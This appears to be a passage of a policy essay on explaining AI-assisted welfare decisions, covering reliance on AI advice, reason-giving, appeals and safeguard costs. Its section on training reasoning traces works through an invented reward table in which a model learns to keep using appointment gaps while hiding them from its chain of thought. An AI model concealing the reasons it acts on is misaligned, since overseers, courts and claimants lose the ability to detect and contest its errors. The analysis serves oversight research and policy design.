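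People judging hotel reviews trusted the system too little. When it disagreed with them, they kept their own answer 72% of the time, although their own judgments were barely better than chance. The recruiters trusted their system too much. Those with the more accurate system spent less time on each candidate and made fewer clicks, apparently because they had stopped checking. The consultants probably copied too much from GPT-4, and a short training session in using it made their results worse. Today's models would do better on the consultants' task, but a better model may also give people less reason to stay alert.

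Standard explanations have not solved this. In several studies Buijsman cites, researchers showed people which inputs most affected a system's answer, or what change would have altered it, and overall performance hardly improved. The participants were also no better at predicting what the system would do next. Buijsman therefore thinks that the explanations failed to help people understand the system, and that the studies show little about what a good explanation could do.

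Explanations have helped when researchers designed them to make an answer easier to check. Buijsman cites two such experiments, from 2023 and 2025, in which people relied less on wrong answers and performed better overall. In a third, from 2024, participants solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot. Those who saw only its answers relied on it more than those who also saw explanations, and kept relying on it when it began making more mistakes.

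An explanation would help the official reviewing the disability claim if it pointed to the page of the March report where a doctor assessed the man's ability to sit. She could check that page in a minute and might find that the model had misread it. She could not check for the gap in his appointments unless the explanation mentioned it. Explanations like this help people catch errors in the stated reasons, but may make unstated reasons harder to notice by drawing attention to the stated ones.

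Warnings are not a reliable substitute. Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use computer predictions of reoffending at sentencing but required that the predictions come with a list of warnings. Engel, who helped test this requirement, reports that participants largely ignored the warnings. More vivid warnings, combined with payments, led participants to follow the machine when it was wrong and their own first judgement had been right.

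### Delay, gaming and lost accuracy

Writing reasons takes time. Judges in Liu's experiment spent an average of 322 seconds on the manslaughter case if they wrote reasons first, and 206 if they didn't. The theft case took 239 seconds with reasons and 81 without, although it contained no improper influence for the writing to correct. An agency that imposed the same delay on every file would make other claimants wait. Its staff might also take less care over the rest of their work, since Engel describes a natural experiment in Israel in which judges with fewer cases handled each one more diligently.

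Officials can reduce the delay by writing only about what is in dispute, as English planning law allows, but their short reasons may then become standard ones. Tetlock and Mellers report a similar worry that process accountability in general can become a ritual in which people put effort into looking rigorous. A simple test would be to swap two claimants' letters and see whether an official who knew both files noticed. If not, the letters explain nothing, and the agency could either stop paying for them or write better ones.

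Another objection is that applicants will use explanations to game the system. Some of what agencies call gaming is correction. The permit applicant who uploads a newer bill has done what the city wanted, and a claimant who sends records from a private clinic has made his file more accurate. Claimants would be gaming the system if they booked monthly appointments they didn't need because they had heard that gaps between appointments counted against them. That would suggest that gaps were a poor measure of disability, and the better response would be to stop relying on them. Secrecy is easier to defend for fraud checks.

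A rule that requires explanations might also force agencies to use simpler, less accurate models. The philosopher Alex London, whom Buijsman discusses, raises this objection about medicine, much as Da Silva does. But in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that simple models are often about as accurate when the data consist of well-organised facts. One of her examples is a short list of rules, based on age, sex and past offences, that predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS. Anyone can read the whole model, so nobody needs a separate explanation that might be wrong.

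Buijsman also cites studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. That is good evidence against assuming that an opaque system must be more accurate, but Rudin's argument applies best to data in tables. A disability file can contain hundreds of pages of letters and doctors' notes, which a list of rules cannot process. The agency could have a language model answer fixed questions about the file, then use a published points system to turn the answers into a recommendation. The model might still misread a document, but the claimant would see how many points he lost because of the mistake.

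### Explanations that persuade too well

The most serious objection is that explanations can make bad decisions easier to accept. In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) write that giving reasons in law serves four functions: improving decisions, making procedures fair, respecting people as autonomous agents, and strengthening the decision-maker's authority. They argue that explaining AI decisions to the people affected largely fails to serve the first three. Having to give reasons may make an official slow down and worry about what colleagues will think, but this social pressure doesn't apply to a model.

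AI explanations can still serve the fourth function, and Wasserman Rozen and colleagues see this as the problem. Language models can write convincing explanations for wrong answers and adapt them to the reader. In one experiment the paper cites, people complied more readily with a computer's request if it came with a justification that contained no real information. The paper also cites a survey of research on explanations, which found that interest in making them persuasive and trusted had grown much faster than interest in showing how systems work.

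This is a strong argument against sending claimants whatever explanation the model writes, but a weaker one against explanations that someone has tested. If engineers rerun the file and the agency tells the claimant that the gap changed the result, what he learns doesn't depend on how well the model writes, and he can use it to contest the decision. A duty to explain can also affect the people who choose and supervise the model. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues allow for this effect but expect it to be small. They also acknowledge that their paper offers no other way to deal with the risks.

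### Why training the trace can backfire

A legislature worried about bad explanations might regulate the model's chain of thought directly. For example, it could require the trace to address the claimant's evidence or forbid it to rely on irrelevant facts. Developers would then have a reason to train their models to produce acceptable traces, which could make the traces less informative.

Training strengthens whatever earns the most reward. In an invented example, a developer trains a model to match officials' past decisions and gives it one point for each match. Using gaps in hospital appointments, which appear in 40 of every 100 files, raises the model's matches from 80 to 88 per 100. The developer wants the model to stop using these gaps, so a reviewer deducts a quarter of a point whenever the model's reasoning trace mentions one.

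| What the model does | Points for matches | Deduction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses gaps and mentions them | 88 | 10 | 78 |
| Ignores gaps | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Uses gaps without mentioning them | 88 | 0 | 88 |

The developer hoped to move the model from the first row to the second, but the third row scores highest. The reviewer can see only the text, so the deduction discourages the model from mentioning gaps without discouraging it from using them. A bigger deduction would not help, because it would never apply to a model that never mentions gaps. The result would be different if the model had to write about gaps to use them, but it can probably notice a gap without writing anything.

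The pressure can also be indirect. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same parts of a model often produce both its reasoning and its final answer, so training the answer to look good may change the reasoning too. If the people who rate a model's answers can see its chain of thought, their preferences may affect later training. Even using traces to find and fix loopholes in training may favour models whose traces reveal less, over several generations.

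Korbak and colleagues think that some training of this kind might make models reason more safely, but that researchers don't yet know how much of it traces can undergo before they stop being useful for monitoring. They would let a developer accept a small loss of monitorability in return for a much better-behaved model. But a law about the content of traces would push every developer toward such training before anyone had measured the damage to monitorability.

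Duties to keep traces and give certain people access to them are safer, because a developer can comply without changing what the model writes. They still create some pressure to change it, since an embarrassing trace could turn up in court. The law could limit that pressure by letting only courts, auditors and claimants' representatives see the traces, and by penalising the agency for a bad decision whether or not the trace showed the reason for it. Otherwise a developer would be worse off for having a model that disclosed gaps in its traces.

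Rules about content can still apply to the letter, and the agency can test the letter against reruns of the file. It would be sensible for an official or a separate model to write the letter, because then nobody would need to train the reviewing model to write pleasing letters, and training would put less pressure on its chain of thought.

### Alternatives when the most is at stake

Agencies can also protect people without explaining the model, for example by testing results. Experienced officials can decide a sample of files again without seeing the model's recommendation, which can reveal errors that no explanation mentions. But people also manipulate measures of results. Tetlock and Mellers describe how managers at the food company Heinz, whose bonuses depended on rising earnings, changed the timing of shipments so that earnings would rise. A welfare agency could raise its accuracy figures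 by including thousands of easy files in the sample, so someone outside the agency should choose it.

An appeal to a human can correct an individual error, and the prospect of an appeal may improve the first decision. In an experiment that Engel describes, decision-makers were more accurate when someone could appeal. In another experiment, panels made fewer mistakes than single judges. An appeal works best if the official who hears it forms her own view before learning what the model recommended.

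Buijsman argues that organisations should avoid using an opaque system whose output is essentially the final decision, because that leaves people only to check it, which they do badly and without good explanations. He proposes having the system help in other ways. For example, software for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests possibilities to consider and tests to run, and doctors then make a diagnosis they can explain from the test results.

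Another of Buijsman's examples comes from health insurance. A system scores each claim, and the company automatically pays those with high enough scores. An employee decides the rest without the system's help and approves many of them. Anyone whose claim is rejected can get an explanation from the employee who rejected it. The company checks a sample of the automatic payments, but nobody needs to explain them to the customers, who got what they asked for.

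The welfare agency could copy this arrangement by having the model renew benefits when the evidence is clear and send the other files to officials without a recommendation. The disability claimant's file might still reach an official because of the gap, but she would have to judge his condition herself and could explain her decision to him.

The model could still do harm. Officials would soon realise that they received only the files the model had not renewed, and might become suspicious of them all. The model could also refer some groups more often than others, as the Dutch tax authority's risk scores did. If officials wrongly ended 5% of the benefits they reviewed, a group with twice as many referrals would have twice as many benefits wrongly ended, even though each letter gave an official's honest reasons. The agency could mix in some files that the model would have renewed, so that officials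 could infer less from a referral, but it would still have to check whether the model referred some groups more often.

Buijsman accepts that an opaque system could sometimes produce better results even when it effectively makes the decision, and that this would be a reason to use it. He doubts that results will often be better when people have to decide whether to follow its recommendations. But most of his evidence comes from experiments with weaker systems than those now available, so an agency should test its own system.

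### Comparing the options for the disability claimant

*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to choose among explanations in three steps. The first is to establish who needs the explanation, how people use the system, how much harm it could do and what the law requires. The second is to see which technical tools are available. The third is to choose how much to explain about the whole system and about each decision, given the costs, including those of creating and storing records. Under this approach, an explanation is worth providing only if its total benefit to society exceeds its total cost.

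Different audiences need different explanations. After a partly self-driving car crashes, investigators need a detailed record of how it made its decisions. A driver on the road needs only an immediate warning that the car has not detected a cyclist.

In the disability case, the explanation is for the claimant, who needs to know what evidence might change the result, and for any court or expert who tests the agency's account. He could lose his home, and the law entitles him to the benefit if he qualifies. To explain its decisions, the agency can rerun his file, keep the model's trace, or replace the model with a points system.

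The final step needs figures. Take again the benefits office that makes 1,000 decisions a year, of which 50 are wrong and cost the claimant $60,000 each. Nobody has measured how many of those errors each safeguard would prevent, but one can calculate how many it would have to prevent to pay for itself:

errors to prevent = yearly cost ÷ $60,000

The costs below are invented, and the last column rounds up to a whole error.

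| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Errors it must prevent, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own explanation in every letter, at $1 each | $1,000 | 1 |
| Letters based on reruns and checked by an official, at $300 each | $300,000 | 5 |
| Officials decide a sample of 100 files again, at $1,500 each | $150,000 | 3 |
| Appeal hearings for 200 people, at $2,000 each | $400,000 | 7 |
| A points system in place of the model | $250,000 | 5, or more if it is less accurate |
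| Officials decide every case without a recommendation, at $600 each | $600,000 | 10 |

The model's own explanation could do more harm than good, even though it costs little. If a convincing letter about the March report persuaded one wrongly refused claimant not to appeal, the loss would be 60 times the cost of all the letters. The other safeguards are less likely to mislead, and each would need to prevent no more than a fifth of the errors to pay for itself.

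Some of them also depend on one another. A tested letter is of little use to a claimant who cannot appeal, and an appeal is much less useful to one who disputes the wrong fact. Together the letters and hearings would cost $700,000 and need to prevent 12 errors. Having officials decide every case would cost almost as much, but they could explain their decisions from their own notes, so the agency could save most of what it would spend on reruns. On these figures, adding appeal hearings would bring the cost to about $1 million, and the arrangement would need to prevent 17 errors, a third of the total. That is worth considering for disability benefits, but not for parking permits.

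The method has two weaknesses. The agency bears most of the costs while claimants bear most of the losses, so an agency that considered only its own budget would choose too little protection. Like the *Mathews* test, the calculation also gives no weight to an explanation that would change nothing. Beaudouin and colleagues partly allow for this by including legal requirements in the first step. If the law guarantees every claimant a true reason, the agency must provide one regardless of the calculation, and can use the method only to decide what to add.

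An agency could collect the missing figures by sending tested letters to a randomly chosen half of its claimants and comparing how many wrong decisions each group got overturned. The best time to run this trial is when the agency first introduces the letters and cannot yet afford them for everyone, because taking away a safeguard that claimants already had would be harder to justify.
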